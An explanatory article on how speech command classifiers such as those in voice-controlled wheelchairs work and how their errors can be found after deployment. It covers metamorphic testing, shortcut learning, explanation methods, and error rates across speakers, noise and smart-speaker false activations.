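# Checking speech command classifiers for errors after deployment

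## How a speech command classifier works

A speech command classifier is a model that assigns a short recording to one word from a small fixed set, such as "stop", "go", "left" and "right". Engineers usually call this task keyword spotting. It is much narrower than dictation because the input is a single word about a second long. The model is small enough to run on a cheap chip inside the device, without a server. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025) lists uses that include home automation, watches, cars, industrial machines and devices that let patients call for help.

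In a voice-controlled wheelchair, the classifier passes its label to the motor controller, which acts on it. If the user says "stop" and the classifier outputs "go", the chair keeps moving. Golshanrad and Faghih (2024) argue in *DeepCover* that such errors can have serious consequences for the user, and that developers must therefore test the model's logic thoroughly and uncover its potential errors during service time, when the released model handles real users' commands.

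What such a check could examine depends on what happens between the microphone and the motor.

### From sound to label

A microphone picks up changes in air pressure, and the device stores a measurement 16,000 times a second. One second of speech becomes a list of 16,000 numbers, called the waveform. *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025) describes a typical system, which converts the waveform into features that are easier to classify and then passes them to a neural network. DeepCover uses the spectrogram, a table of how strong each frequency is at each moment.

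A tutorial from TensorFlow, Google's open-source machine-learning library, shows the conversion. Its code takes 255 samples (about 16 milliseconds of sound), computes the strength of 129 evenly spaced frequencies between 0 and 8,000 hertz, then moves forward by 128 samples and repeats. A one-second clip has room for 124 such steps, so the spectrogram has 124 rows and 129 columns. Its 15,996 numbers are almost as many as the waveform had, but they are more useful because they are arranged by time and frequency. The hiss at the start of "stop" now appears as high values in the high-frequency columns of a few neighbouring rows.

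Golshanrad and Faghih feed spectrograms of this size to a recurrent neural network. A recurrent network works through the rows in order and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next. In the simplest version the update is

h_t = tanh(W x_t + U h_(t-1) + b)

Here x_t is row t of the spectrogram, which has 129 numbers. h_(t-1) is the hidden state from the previous row and h_t is the new one; in DeepCover each holds 64 numbers. W is a 64-by-129 table of weights that sets how much each frequency raises or lowers each of the 64 numbers. U is a 64-by-64 table that does the same for the old hidden state, and b is a list of 64 constants. The function tanh maps every result into the range from −1 to 1. The same W, U and b apply to all 124 rows, so the update rule has 12,416 numbers in total. A training procedure set all of them, and no engineer wrote a description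 of how "stop" sounds.

The simple update does badly on long inputs. Each step overwrites the hidden state, so what the network stored about the opening "s" tends to fade over the hundred or so rows that follow. The corrections that training passes back through those rows shrink as well. Golshanrad and Faghih dropped their simple network from the speech experiments because its accuracy was poor, and kept two more complex designs. One, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), dates from 1997 and keeps a second list of numbers alongside the hidden state. At every step, it computes new gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old list to keep, how much new content to add, and how much of the result to copy into the hidden state.

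A gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014, doesn't keep the additional list that an LSTM does. One gate sets how much of each old value to keep, and new content supplies the rest. If the gate keeps 90% of an old value, new content supplies the other 10%. Another gate controls how much of the old state is used to calculate the new content. A GRU has fewer weights than an LSTM of the same size and takes less computation to train.

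After the last row, an output layer combines the 64 numbers of the final hidden state into eight scores, one for each command. The command with the highest score becomes the label.

TensorFlow's tutorial prints a set of such scores from a convolutional network rather than a recurrent one. For a clip of someone saying "no", the score was 4.26 for "no", 2.53 for "go" and 1.10 for "down", and the other five were negative. The usual conversion to probabilities raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which here gives 82% for "no", 14% for "go" and 3% for "down". If a controller receives only the label "no", the information that "go" ranked second is lost.

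The network outputs numbers in a fixed order, and a list in the surrounding code matches each number to a word. In the code for the tutorial's bar chart of this same result, the list is in the wrong order, so the tallest bar is wrongly labeled "go". No analysis of the network would reveal this error, because the network's output was correct and the mistake is in the surrounding code.

### The recordings and the accuracy figure

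Much of the research on command words takes its examples from one collection, which Warden describes in *Speech Commands* (2018). Warden, then at Google, released a first version in August 2017 with 64,727 clips from 1,881 speakers. The second version has 105,829 clips of 35 words from 2,618 speakers. Volunteers recorded themselves through a web page that displayed one word at a time, using whatever phone or laptop microphone they had. Warden wanted realistic sound, but for privacy he asked people to be alone in a room with the door closed. Software cut each recording down to its loudest second. One crowd worker then listened to each clip and typed the word they heard. Warden removed every clip where the typed word did not match the displayed one, so at least one person could understand each clip that remains. The collection is still heavily used. For example, *Google Speech Commands benchmarks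 tests with new dataset extension* (2026) re-tests four published model families on it.

DeepCover uses a smaller version of Speech Commands with eight words: "yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "stop" and "go". Golshanrad and Faghih say it has 65,000 recordings, but TensorFlow's loading code finds 8,000 files in the set that TensorFlow distributes. The 8,000 figure must be right for that set, since even the full second version of Speech Commands has only about 31,000 clips of those eight words. The 65,000 figure may come from the full first version, which has about that many recordings across all its words.

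Developers divide such a collection into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The training procedure repeatedly adjusts the network's weights on the training set until the right word tends to get the highest score. Developers use the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training. They keep the test set out of both steps so that it gives an estimate of accuracy on recordings that played no part in building the network. Warden assigns each clip to a set by a calculation on its file name, which keeps clips from moving from the test set to the training set in a later release.

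Accuracy is the share of clips that get the right label. TensorFlow's tutorial trains a classifier on 6,400 of the 8,000 clips. The classifier's accuracy was 88% on the training set in the last pass, 85% on the validation set and 83% (693 of 832 clips) on the test set. Accuracy counts a "stop" labelled "go" and a "yes" labelled "left" as one mistake each, so on its own it doesn't show which commands the classifier gets wrong.

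Warden's own test is harder in one respect. Besides ten commands, it has labels for unknown words and for silence, with equal numbers of clips for all twelve labels. His baseline network scored 88.2% on this test. The eight-word set has neither extra label, so a network trained on it must label every sound as one of the eight commands, even a cough or a slammed door.

### What the device adds

A test clip contains one word, roughly centred, but a device in use receives continuous sound, most of it silence, noise or speech meant for someone else, with nothing to mark where a word begins. The device therefore runs the classifier repeatedly on the most recent stretch of audio, and ordinary code turns the resulting scores into single commands.

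TensorFlow's *recognize commands* (2019) is a short example of that layer. It averages the scores over a window of recent results, so one stray reading has little effect. It reports a new command only if the top average exceeds a threshold, the top word differs from the last one reported, and a minimum time has passed since that report. Without the rule against repeats, one spoken "left" would turn the chair several times, because several overlapping stretches of audio contain it.

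The same rule can hold back a command that the user needs. The minimum gap applies to every word, not only to a repeat of the last one. If someone says "go" and then immediately "stop", the code reports "stop" only if its average score is still the highest when the gap ends. The code can therefore delay or miss "stop" even if the classifier labelled both words correctly.

Other products use variants of this scheme. *Detection settings*, from the low-power chip maker Nordic Semiconductor, describes a system in which each command has its own threshold and its own number of consecutive predictions that must exceed it. It advises raising either value if the device responds when nobody gave the command, and lowering either if the device fails to respond. Developers can test the values with a microphone in a browser, but according to the company's *Live testing*, they must then copy them into the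 device's firmware by hand. Separate settings allow a wheelchair maker to make "stop" easier to trigger than "go" if it judges a needless halt to be the lesser harm.

Three kinds of error can come out at the end:

- A wrong word: the user says one command and the device reports another.
- A missed word: the user says a command and the device reports nothing in time.
- A false detection: the device reports a command where nobody spoke. Benchmarks for a single trigger phrase also count responses to other speech.

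Raising the threshold reduces false triggers but causes more missed words. At a threshold of 90%, the classifier would miss the tutorial's "no", which scored 82%. At a lower threshold, it would accept the "no" but also mistake more coughs for commands. The choice of command words also affects errors. Nordic Semiconductor's *Requirements and best practices* warns that "stop" and "top" are similar enough to cause false triggers.

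Warden measured all three on a ten-minute stream of words and noise. By default, a detection counted as timely if it fell within 750 milliseconds of the true moment. His baseline network, which was right on 88.2% of separate clips, produced the correct word for 46% of the spoken words, a wrong word for 3%, and nothing in time for the remaining 51%. It made no false detections. One would expect this pattern from a strict threshold, so the settings, rather than the network, may explain part of the drop. Either way, accuracy on separate clips was a poor guide to what a user would have experienced.

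MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, added a streaming test to version 1.3 of MLPerf Tiny, its suite for very small devices, with results in September 2025. The test uses a 20-minute synthetic recording that contains the word "Marvin" 50 times amid music, speech and traffic, and a detection counts only within one second of the end of the word. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* allows at most eight false detections and eight misses. A system can pass while missing about one "Marvin" in six and responding to something else every two and a half minutes on average. Those error rates may be tolerable for waking a smart speaker. Voice assistants can also add later stages that re-examine the audio, as Microsoft's *keyword recognition overview* describes, but because a later stage runs only when the earlier one has detected the keyword, it can cancel false detections but not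 recover misses.

### The networks that small devices run in 2025 and 2026

Recurrent networks are not the usual choice for this task. Garai and Samui reviewed almost 250 papers from 2010 to 2025 and found that convolutional networks account for 43.9% of the literature, plain deep networks for 36.6%, and transformers, which relate every time step directly to every other, for 12.2%. Combined convolutional and recurrent networks make up 4.9% and LSTMs 2.4%. These figures cover research rather than products on sale, but the benchmarks show a similar pattern.

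A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole spectrogram, much as an image classifier does with a photograph, and has no hidden state that passes from one time step to the next. Its appeal on a small chip is economy. Garai and Samui put the memory of typical target devices below two megabytes. MLCommons specifies a convolutional network with 38,600 weights for its keyword spotting test and requires 90% accuracy from it, and the network for the "Marvin" test is convolutional too. Bartoli, Bondini and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Efficiency in Keyword Spotting*, compared four designs for microcontrollers, all of them convolutional. Their own reached an F1 score of 92.4% with 14,400 weights. (F1 is a single figure that falls both when a model misses words and when it reports words wrongly.)

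Recurrent layers are still in use, and *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices* (2025) counts them among the later developments in the field, as components that encode the audio. But the designs that dominate the small-device benchmarks do not have them, which limits where DeepCover's method can be used. Golshanrad and Faghih build their checks from the values of h_t at each of the 124 steps, and the networks that MLCommons specifies have no h_t to record.

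## What a logic error is in a trained network

DeepCover's checks need a recurrent network, but the errors they target can occur in a trained network of any design. Golshanrad and Faghih write about analysing and testing the "logic" of speech command classifiers, a term from ordinary programming that doesn't easily apply to trained networks.

A programmer makes a logic error when the code runs but does not follow the intended rules. For example, in code that blocks repeated commands, the programmer might type "same" instead of "different". The program would then run but ignore every new command. A colleague can find the mistake by comparing the line with the rule.

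With a trained network, the colleague has nothing to compare the weights with, because no document states what they should be. Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, ask how anyone could specify that an image classifier should label images correctly. Speech classifiers have the same problem. A written rule that picked out every acceptable "stop", in any voice and any room, would be a working speech recogniser, and engineers train networks because they don't know how to write such a rule.

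### A working definition

Developers still know that the label should match the spoken word and that certain pairs of recordings should get the same label. A network's decision logic is the way it gets from an input to a label, which training produced and nobody wrote down. A logic error is a wrong or inconsistent output that comes from this decision logic. An output is wrong if the label differs from the word the person said. Two outputs are inconsistent if they can't both be right given how the recordings relate, even when nobody knows which one is wrong.

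Some failures look like logic errors to the user but have another source. If a passing lorry drowns out the word, no decision logic could recover it reliably. Developers can test for this by playing the recording to people, as Warden did. They can also easily distinguish a logic error from a fault in the surrounding code, like the one in TensorFlow's bar chart, if the device stores the network's scores.

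A change in the input population is a different kind of explanation because it concerns many recordings rather than one. If children start using a wheelchair whose classifier was trained on adult voices, the error rate can rise even if the weights do not change. Labelling a child's clear "stop" as "up" is still a logic error, and the change in users explains why such errors have become more frequent.

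### Four recordings that test the definition

Labelling a clear "go" as "no" is a logic error if listeners agree that the word is "go" and the network's own top score is for "no". Identifying this error requires someone to know what the user said.

**Labelling a noisy clip correctly but its clean original wrongly** is also a logic error, and here the evidence for blaming the decision logic is stronger. Noise adds no information about which word was spoken, so if the noisy clip contains enough for the right label, the clean one does too, and an unintelligible recording can't explain the mistake. A wrong word list in the surrounding code can't easily explain it either, since both clips used the same list.

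A network can reach the correct label through a recording artefact. Suppose that most of the "stop" clips in a training set came from a phone with a faint hum, and the network learned to output "stop" when the hum is present. Its output on those clips is correct, so by the definition there is no logic error, even though the decision logic is faulty. The errors appear when someone says "stop" into a phone without the hum, or says "go" into the phone that has it.

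Measuring accuracy on test clips from the same collection doesn't expose this fault, because those clips contain the hum too. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, produced the effect on purpose by adding coughs to only the "happy" recordings in a set of emotional speech. The classifier's AUC for "happy" (the chance that a random happy clip gets a higher score than a random clip of another emotion) rose from 0.761 to 0.943. The classifier had improved by the usual measure, but much of the gain came from detecting coughs.

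In a follow-up, *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained classifiers on sounds that always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter or running liquid with a woman speaking, then tested them on clips with and without the second sound. The liquid classifier's recall, averaged over liquid and non-liquid clips, was 0.847 with speech and 0.579 without it. A classifier that never answered "liquid" would score 0.5 on this measure. Recall fell significantly for four of the five classifiers when the second sound was missing, but not for the one trained on dogs with ticking clocks, so a correlation in the training data doesn't always become part of a classifier's decision logic.

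Accidental artefacts of this kind turn up in medical speech collections. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, cut the speech out of five such collections and trained classifiers on the remaining silence. In a collection of people who stutter, classifiers identified where a recording took place with an F1 score of 0.89 from silence, against 0.85 from the full recordings. In a collection of dysarthric speech (slurred speech from poor muscle control), they separated patients from healthy speakers with a score of 0.90 from silence, against 0.87 from the full audio. The dysarthria scores are rough because the collection has only 15 speakers, so a test set of one-fifth of them is about three people. The pattern did not hold in a collection on Parkinson's disease, where classifiers scored 0.46 on silence and 0.74 on full recordings of the same people.

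None of these experiments used command words, and Speech Commands is probably less exposed to this problem. In medical collections, patients and healthy speakers are often recorded in different rooms, whereas Warden's volunteers contributed about 40 clips each on average, so one person's microphone and room appear under many different words. Developers could check for the problem with little effort by training a classifier on the silent parts alone, as Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024) suggest in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*. If the classifier beats chance, the recording conditions reveal the label. The paper also warns that if the classifier fails to beat chance after noise reduction, the artefact may still remain in the parts with speech.

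Whether labelling a cough "stop" is a logic error depends on the labels the network has. DeepCover's network has only command labels, so any label it gives a cough is wrong. The fault lies with the people who chose the label set, or with a threshold in the surrounding code that let the result through. Warden's twelve-label network could have output "unknown", so "stop" would be a logic error there. It would also go against the stated purpose of his collection, to help people build models that rarely respond to background noise or unrelated speech.

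### Rules that relate two recordings

A program can look for pairs like the noisy clip and its clean original by itself, which gives them a practical advantage over the other cases. Software engineers call the technique metamorphic testing. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces it to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. A tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. For example, a tester who doesn't know the square of 7,391 still knows that −7,391 must have the same square. If a program returns different results for the two numbers, at least one is wrong.

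Christakis and colleagues connect this technique with k-safety properties, an idea from the mathematical study of programs. A k-safety property is a rule that takes k runs of the model to check. The rule "A person with no income should be denied a loan" takes one run. "If a person is denied a loan and their income falls, they should still be denied" takes two, one for each income, so it is a 2-safety property. One rule from Christakis and colleagues, for a simulated lunar lander whose engines behave partly at random, compares ten landings on a high surface with ten on a lower one, so it is a 20-safety property.

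They built a language called NOMOS for writing such rules. A developer describes the inputs, the code that runs the model and the condition that must hold afterwards. NOMOS turns the description into a program that generates tests and records every case where the condition fails.

For speech commands, they wrote one rule. If a command with white noise gets the right label, the clean version must get the right label too. White noise is a steady hiss with equal strength at all frequencies. With x for the clean clip, x′ for the noisy one, y for the true word and f for the network, the rule is

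f(x′) = y ⇒ f(x) = y

The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true", so only one of the four possible outcomes breaks the rule:

| Noisy version | Clean original | Result |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | pass |
| correct | wrong | violation |
| wrong | correct | pass |
| wrong | wrong | pass |

Christakis and colleagues tested a convolutional network trained on spectrograms of Speech Commands clips, which had reached 84% accuracy. The program drew a random clip from the test set, added noise and ran the network on both versions, repeating this 5,000 times. They ran the procedure with ten random seeds, and it found an average of 14.2 unique violations per seed.

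That number is small partly because most of the 5,000 tests could not have failed. A violation requires a wrong label on the clean clip, and a network with 84% accuracy mislabels about 16% of clips, or roughly 800 in 5,000 draws. Most of those 800 passed because the network also mislabeled the noisy version.

### What a violation proves

A violation of the white-noise rule means that the network mislabeled a clean recording, if the stored true label is right. An ordinary accuracy count on the same test set would also include this mistake. The violation also suggests that the quality of the recording didn't cause the error, since the network labeled a noisier version correctly.

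This reason is good but not conclusive, because the network may have got the noisy version right by luck. If a clip's scores for "go" and "no" are almost equal, a little noise can tip the result either way. Noise could also supply a missing cue. For example, the network might label a "stop" with a faint "s" correctly only after someone adds hiss, because hiss and "s" both put energy into the high frequencies. A developer can repeat the test with different noise samples at different volumes. If the network gets the noisy versions right nearly every time, luck is unlikely.

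Some rules also produce false alarms. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, checked 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be true faults. Many of the others arose because rewording a text can change its meaning, or because two different answers were both acceptable. Command words should produce fewer false alarms, since moderate hiss doesn't turn "left" into another word and each clip has one right label, so the 62% is not a reliable estimate for speech.

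A violation doesn't identify its cause. In ordinary software, a failed test leads the programmer to a line of code, but Terragni notes that the cause of a model's failure may be spread over its parameters, with no single place to repair. Developers can still train the model on its failures. Christakis and colleagues did this for the lunar lander, though not for speech, by starting some practice landings from situations that had broken a rule. The best resulting model had fewer violations in eight of ten training runs.

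We learn less when a network passes a rule than when it breaks one. A network never breaks the white-noise rule if it mislabels every recording, or if it labels every clean clip correctly. Christakis and colleagues found a related problem in their loan and criminal-records models, where four of the rules held only because the varied feature almost never affected the output.

### Skipping runs that cannot change the result

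Each of these tests runs the network twice, so thousands of tests take a lot of computing time. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models* (Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) extends NOMOS with a tool called LAZ that skips unnecessary runs. Suppose the true word is "go" and the network has labelled the clean clip "go". The white-noise rule then holds whatever the network would output for the noisy clip, so LAZ skips that run.

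LAZ finds such cases automatically. Before each run, it treats every output it doesn't yet have as a range of possible values and checks whether the rule holds for the whole range or fails for the whole range. If either is true, the remaining runs can't change the result. For example, suppose the lunar lander has landed safely six times on the high surface and twice on the lower one, with three attempts left there. It can land safely on the lower surface at most five times, so the rule has already failed and LAZ skips the rest of the test.

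The order of the runs also affects speed. If the noisy clip goes first, LAZ can skip the clean run only when the noisy label is wrong. LAZ therefore tries both orders on a tenth of the tests and uses the faster one for the rest.

LAZ skipped an average of 872.8 of 2,000 runs (43.6%) on the speech rule, with 1,000 tests and five random seeds. That is close to the 840 or so runs that would be unnecessary if the clean clip always went first and the network were right 84% of the time. The analysis took 16.17% of the total testing time. It would have taken far more if LAZ didn't store its results, because 98.4% of the checks repeated an earlier one and only 16 needed a new calculation. Across all 32 rules in the study, LAZ found the same number of violations as NOMOS and ran a median of 33% more tests per second.

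### Commands without a true label

Neither tool can apply the white-noise rule to a wheelchair in use, because the rule contains y, the true word. NOMOS takes y from the dataset, but a user's speech to the chair has no such label.

A developer can drop y and ask only for agreement. Let T be a change that leaves the word intact, such as a slightly lower volume, a shift of a few hundredths of a second or a faint hiss. The rule becomes

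f(T(x)) = f(x)

If a classifier labels a recording "go" and a quieter copy of it "no", at least one label is wrong, and a tester can confirm this without knowing the correct label. *Metamorphic Testing for Pose Estimation Systems (2025)* makes the same point about software that locates people's limbs in images. DeepCruiser, a 2018 testing tool for recurrent networks, also creates its audio tests by altering recordings in ways that should preserve the words.

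Unlike the NOMOS rule, the label-free rule is also violated when the network labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly. With heavy noise, it would therefore flag many commands that the network had labelled correctly, so the changes have to be mild. The label-free rule also takes more computation. Once the network has labelled the original, the result still depends entirely on the copy's label, so LAZ's method has nothing to skip. A device that checks every command against one altered copy must run the network twice per command.

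Its main weakness is that a consistently wrong network passes. If the network labels a clear "go" as "no", and does the same for the quieter, shifted and hissing copies, the rule detects no error. Mild changes make this more likely because they leave most of the cause of the error in place. If a network makes 100 errors and 80 of them remain after the change, the check can reveal at most 20, however many commands it examines. Cho and colleagues found a similar limit with language models. Tests against known labels detected more faults overall, while metamorphic tests added some that the labelled data had missed.

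If the classifier recognizes "stop" by a background hum, that error is also hard to detect this way, because a quieter copy of the recording still contains the hum and is still labeled "stop". To expose the error, a developer would have to suspect the background and then remove or replace it.

### Looking for the cause

Since a violation doesn't identify its cause, researchers have tried to study more directly what a network responds to. In *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (2019), Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues tried to generate sounds that a command classifier would strongly assign to each word, so that people could listen to them. Their convolutional network classified the 35 words in Speech Commands with 82.75% accuracy.

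The method, activation maximization, adjusts the network's input and keeps its weights fixed, the reverse of training. It starts from random noise, calculates how a small change to each number in the spectrogram would affect the score for, say, "stop", and changes every number slightly in the direction that raises the score. After many repetitions, the network labels the result "stop".

By itself, this produced spectrograms that looked like scattered dots. The original network assigned them to the target word 96.8% of the time, but a separately trained network of the same design did so only 7.6% of the time. Soomro and colleagues then added a decoder, a network trained to turn short codes into spectrograms of speech, and adjusted the code instead of the spectrogram. This kept the results closer to real speech, and the second network assigned them to the target word 67.5% of the time.

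The 7.6% figure is relevant to the cough because it implies that a network will label as "stop" many inputs that are nothing like speech, and that these inputs differ from one trained network to the next.

The experiment was less useful for finding the causes of errors. Listeners rated the sounds from 1, completely unclear speech, to 5. With the decoder, 23 of the 35 words averaged above 1.5, so many of the sounds were barely recognisable. The second network mostly classified the generated samples of "go", "up" and "tree" as other words. Soomro and colleagues also plotted how the method moved misclassified clips and concluded that differences between speakers contributed strongly to the errors. They based this conclusion on a two-dimensional plot and did not test it, for example by retraining the network with more varied speakers. Later work on generated speech has aimed to find failures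 rather than explain them. In *Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems*, Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco (2026) used a text-to-speech model to make natural-sounding sentences that the transcription system Whisper got wrong.

Recent explanation methods estimate which parts of a real recording affected the classifier's output. Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues divide a recording into pieces of a tenth of a second, silence random groups of pieces, and run the classifier on about 3,000 such versions. A simpler model then estimates how much each piece contributed to the score. On the classifier that had learned to associate coughs with happiness, the method gave the coughs high importance, with an AUC of 0.92 for telling cough from non-cough pieces. For a network that detects the word "little" in longer sentences, it identified the pieces containing the word almost perfectly. That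 test used only sentences the network had classified correctly, so it doesn't show how well the method explains errors.

When each explanation covers a single recording, a person has to notice the pattern across them. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) automated part of this step. Six audio-language models described the important pieces of 30 clips per class, and a language model grouped the descriptions into recurring themes. For the applause classifier, the top theme was "laughter". The method clearly named three of the four misleading sounds that the classifiers had learned. It described the fourth, wind, only as "continuous sound", so a person would have had to follow up by listening.

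All such explanations should be treated with caution. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025) trained the same speech model nine times with different random seeds. On a set of spoken commands, the nine versions agreed on nearly every label. They then used four standard methods to find the most important fifth of each recording, and compared the results between versions. Chance would give an overlap of about 20%. At fine time resolution, even the best method's overlap didn't exceed 50% on most tasks. Agreement reached an acceptable level only when they removed whole words at a time, on tasks where particular words decide the answer.

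Shen and colleagues attribute the low overlap to a fault in the methods because they assume that equally accurate versions of a model rely on similar features. That assumption may be false, since the versions agreed only moderately on the few recordings where at least one of them made an error. Their decision logic may therefore have differed.

Either way, the result limits what a developer can learn about single-word commands. Removing the whole word from a clip of "go" leaves nothing to classify, so to find out why a network labelled the clip "no", the developer has to compare parts of the word, especially the opening consonant. Explanations at that level of detail changed from one training run to the next.

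## How recognition in service differs from recognition in tests

Developers can't reliably find a network's faults by examining its weights or explanations of its outputs, so they depend on test accuracy to estimate how often it will fail. That estimate holds only for recordings like those in the test set. In service, the speaker, room, words, timing and chip may all differ.

Most measurements of these differences come from models that transcribe whole sentences and smart speakers that wait for a wake word such as "Alexa", rather than from command classifiers. Nearly all were made in arranged tests, even for products that people have at home. Error rates for command classifiers counted from real users' everyday commands are hard to find.

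Test accuracy can also be too high from the start. In *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development*, Ng, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that across 59 classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease from speech, reported accuracy fell as the datasets grew, although a properly trained classifier should improve with more data. They attribute this partly to data leakage, in which information from the test set reaches the training process, and partly to the tendency to publish only the best results. Leakage can happen gradually as developers repeatedly choose designs by their scores on the same test set. Speech Commands is far larger than most clinical collections, but researchers have compared models on it for years, so its scores may be inflated in the same way.

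### Speakers

Like command words, street names are short and hard to guess from the rest of the sentence. Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry, I Didn’t Catch That*, asked 78 people in the United States to say "I'm on" followed by each of the names of 29 San Francisco boulevards. They ran the 2,262 recordings through 15 transcription models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft. On average, the models got the street name wrong 44% of the time, not counting harmless misspellings. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a company blog post about the same recordings, gives 39%, with no explanation for the difference.

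Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Whisper-Large, OpenAI's biggest model in the test, had a word error rate of 14% but got 27% of the street names wrong.

Accuracy was 64% for people whose only primary language was English and 46% for people with other primary languages. The second figure seems to be based on ten speakers. Another 49 speakers named both English and another language. If they had also scored 46%, the overall error rate would have been about 50% rather than 44%.

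Zhou and colleagues looked up the transcripts from one small model, Whisper-Base, in Google Maps to see how its mistakes would affect a taxi journey. The transcribed place was on average 1.26 miles' drive from the intended one for English speakers and 2.4 miles for other speakers. These averages exclude six errors of more than 20 miles and the 9% of recordings for which the map found no location. Further training on fewer than 1,000 synthetic recordings with varied pronunciations raised accuracy for the other speakers by nearly 60% relative to the original model, so unfamiliar pronunciation probably caused many of the errors.

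None of the 15 models is a command classifier. They can output any word, and many San Francisco street names have foreign origins that make their pronunciation vary. In a part of the experiment closer to the classifier's task, the researchers gave the full list of 29 names to the models that accept written instructions, and average accuracy was still only 76%. A command classifier's error rate should be lower than 24%, because eight common words should be easier to tell apart than 29 street names. But two findings still apply to command classifiers. A short list of options doesn't remove the errors, and an average can hide a group of users for whom the system works much less well.

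How much accuracy a classifier loses on accented speech also depends on the model and the words. In *Keyword Spotting with Hyper-Matched Filters for Small Footprint Devices*, keyword spotters lost only a little accuracy on second-language speakers of English, although they had not been trained on such speech.

For a voice-controlled wheelchair, impaired speech matters at least as much as accent, since some conditions that stop people walking also weaken the muscles used for speech. *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (2025) cites earlier studies where word error rates often exceeded 30% for moderate dysarthria and 60% for severe cases. Commands are easier to recognize than spontaneous speech. In *Robust Cross-Etiology and Speaker-Independent Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2025), the word error rate was 7.92% when dysarthric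 speakers gave commands to a digital assistant and 19.29% when they spoke spontaneously. Errors rose with the severity of the impairment for both kinds of speech.

People can also speak differently for reasons that have little to do with muscles, such as dementia. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) tested Whisper on recordings of older adults reading scripted commands such as "Alexa, tell me my reminders." The word error rate averaged about 0.12 for people without cognitive impairment and 0.32 for people with dementia, who spoke more slowly and quietly. A larger version of Whisper made fewer errors for everyone and helped people with dementia most. A classifier that has to fit in two megabytes of memory can't improve much by getting larger.

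A speech command classifier's small vocabulary may help people with severe dysarthria. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, for these speakers, small-vocabulary recognisers trained on one person's voice can outperform general ones. Accuracy on recordings of Warden's volunteers would be a poor guide to how well such a recogniser works for its user, so the developer would need test recordings of that user.

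### Rooms, microphones and noise

Keyword spotters often do worse when noise is loud compared with the voice or when the speaker is far from the microphone, according to *AdaKWS* (2025), which proposes a way for the model to adapt on the device. Distance should matter less on a wheelchair than on a smart speaker, because the microphone can sit close to the user's mouth. Noise is still a problem, and it changes as the chair moves from a bedroom to a street.

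Two wheelchair projects tested this directly. For *WeHelp* (2024), four people repeated commands such as "go to the left" at several levels of background noise. Recognition remained good despite the noise but depended heavily on the speaker's accent. With only four speakers, though, the effect of accent is hard to separate from that of other differences between voices. *Voice-controlled autonomous navigation for smart wheelchairs using ROS-based SLAM* used 200 commands, recorded in conditions from quiet to noisy and based on five instructions ("forward", "backward", "left", "right" and "stop"). The word error rate was 6.7%, or about 13 wrong words in 200 if each command was a single word.

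Some products adjust their settings to the sound around them. In *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020) gained full access to an Amazon Echo's software and found that its wake word classifier gives each stretch of sound a score between 0 and 1. The Echo normally responds to scores above 0.57, but its threshold falls to 0.43 while it is playing music or handling a call. A sound that scores 0.5 therefore wakes the device during a song but not in a silent room. Testing separate clips at one fixed threshold doesn't reproduce these changes, so the results may not match how the device behaves in service.

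### Sounds that are not commands

Most of the evidence on false detections in continuous sound comes from smart speakers. Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (*When Speakers Are All Ears*, 2020) played 134 hours of television drama and comedy, just over a million words, to speakers with Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft assistants. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain, filmed the speakers' lights to detect activations, and used the subtitles to exclude any activation near a real wake word.

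The highest rate they report, 0.95 false activations an hour, presumably comes from particular shows, because no device in the American test averaged that many. The worst one, Harman Kardon's Invoke, which runs Microsoft's assistant, had 54 distinct false activations over the 134 hours, or about 0.4 an hour. MLCommons' "Marvin" test allows far more, the equivalent of 24 an hour, although its recording also contains music and traffic.

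These tests used real products in an insulated laboratory cabinet and played television dialogue, which differs from household conversation. A small check outside the cabinet gave similar results. Both smart-speaker studies are six years old, and manufacturers can update wake-word models over the internet, so current rates may differ.

Dubois and colleagues then replayed the passages that had caused false activations, ten more times for most devices. Most of the activations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the plays. Google's speaker was the most consistent, with about a fifth of its activations recurring in more than three quarters of the plays. The soundtrack was the same each time, but room noise varies slightly and the device may start its analysis at a different instant. The speakers often failed what was in effect a metamorphic test with very mild changes.

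Many activations that were consistent on Amazon's speakers in November 2019 had become rare by February 2020. The researchers suspect that Amazon was adapting its wake-word detection, perhaps to voices the devices had already picked up. If so, a device in service can run a different classifier from the one its maker tested a few months earlier.

Developers can also search for confusing phrases in advance. Schönherr and colleagues took words from a pronouncing dictionary and calculated how far each was from a wake word. The distance is the number of speech sounds someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn one into the other, with swaps between similar sounds counting for less. They used a speech synthesiser to say the closest candidates and found false triggers for all 11 smart speakers they tested. The same search would work for "stop", for which Nordic Semiconductor already warns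 about "top".

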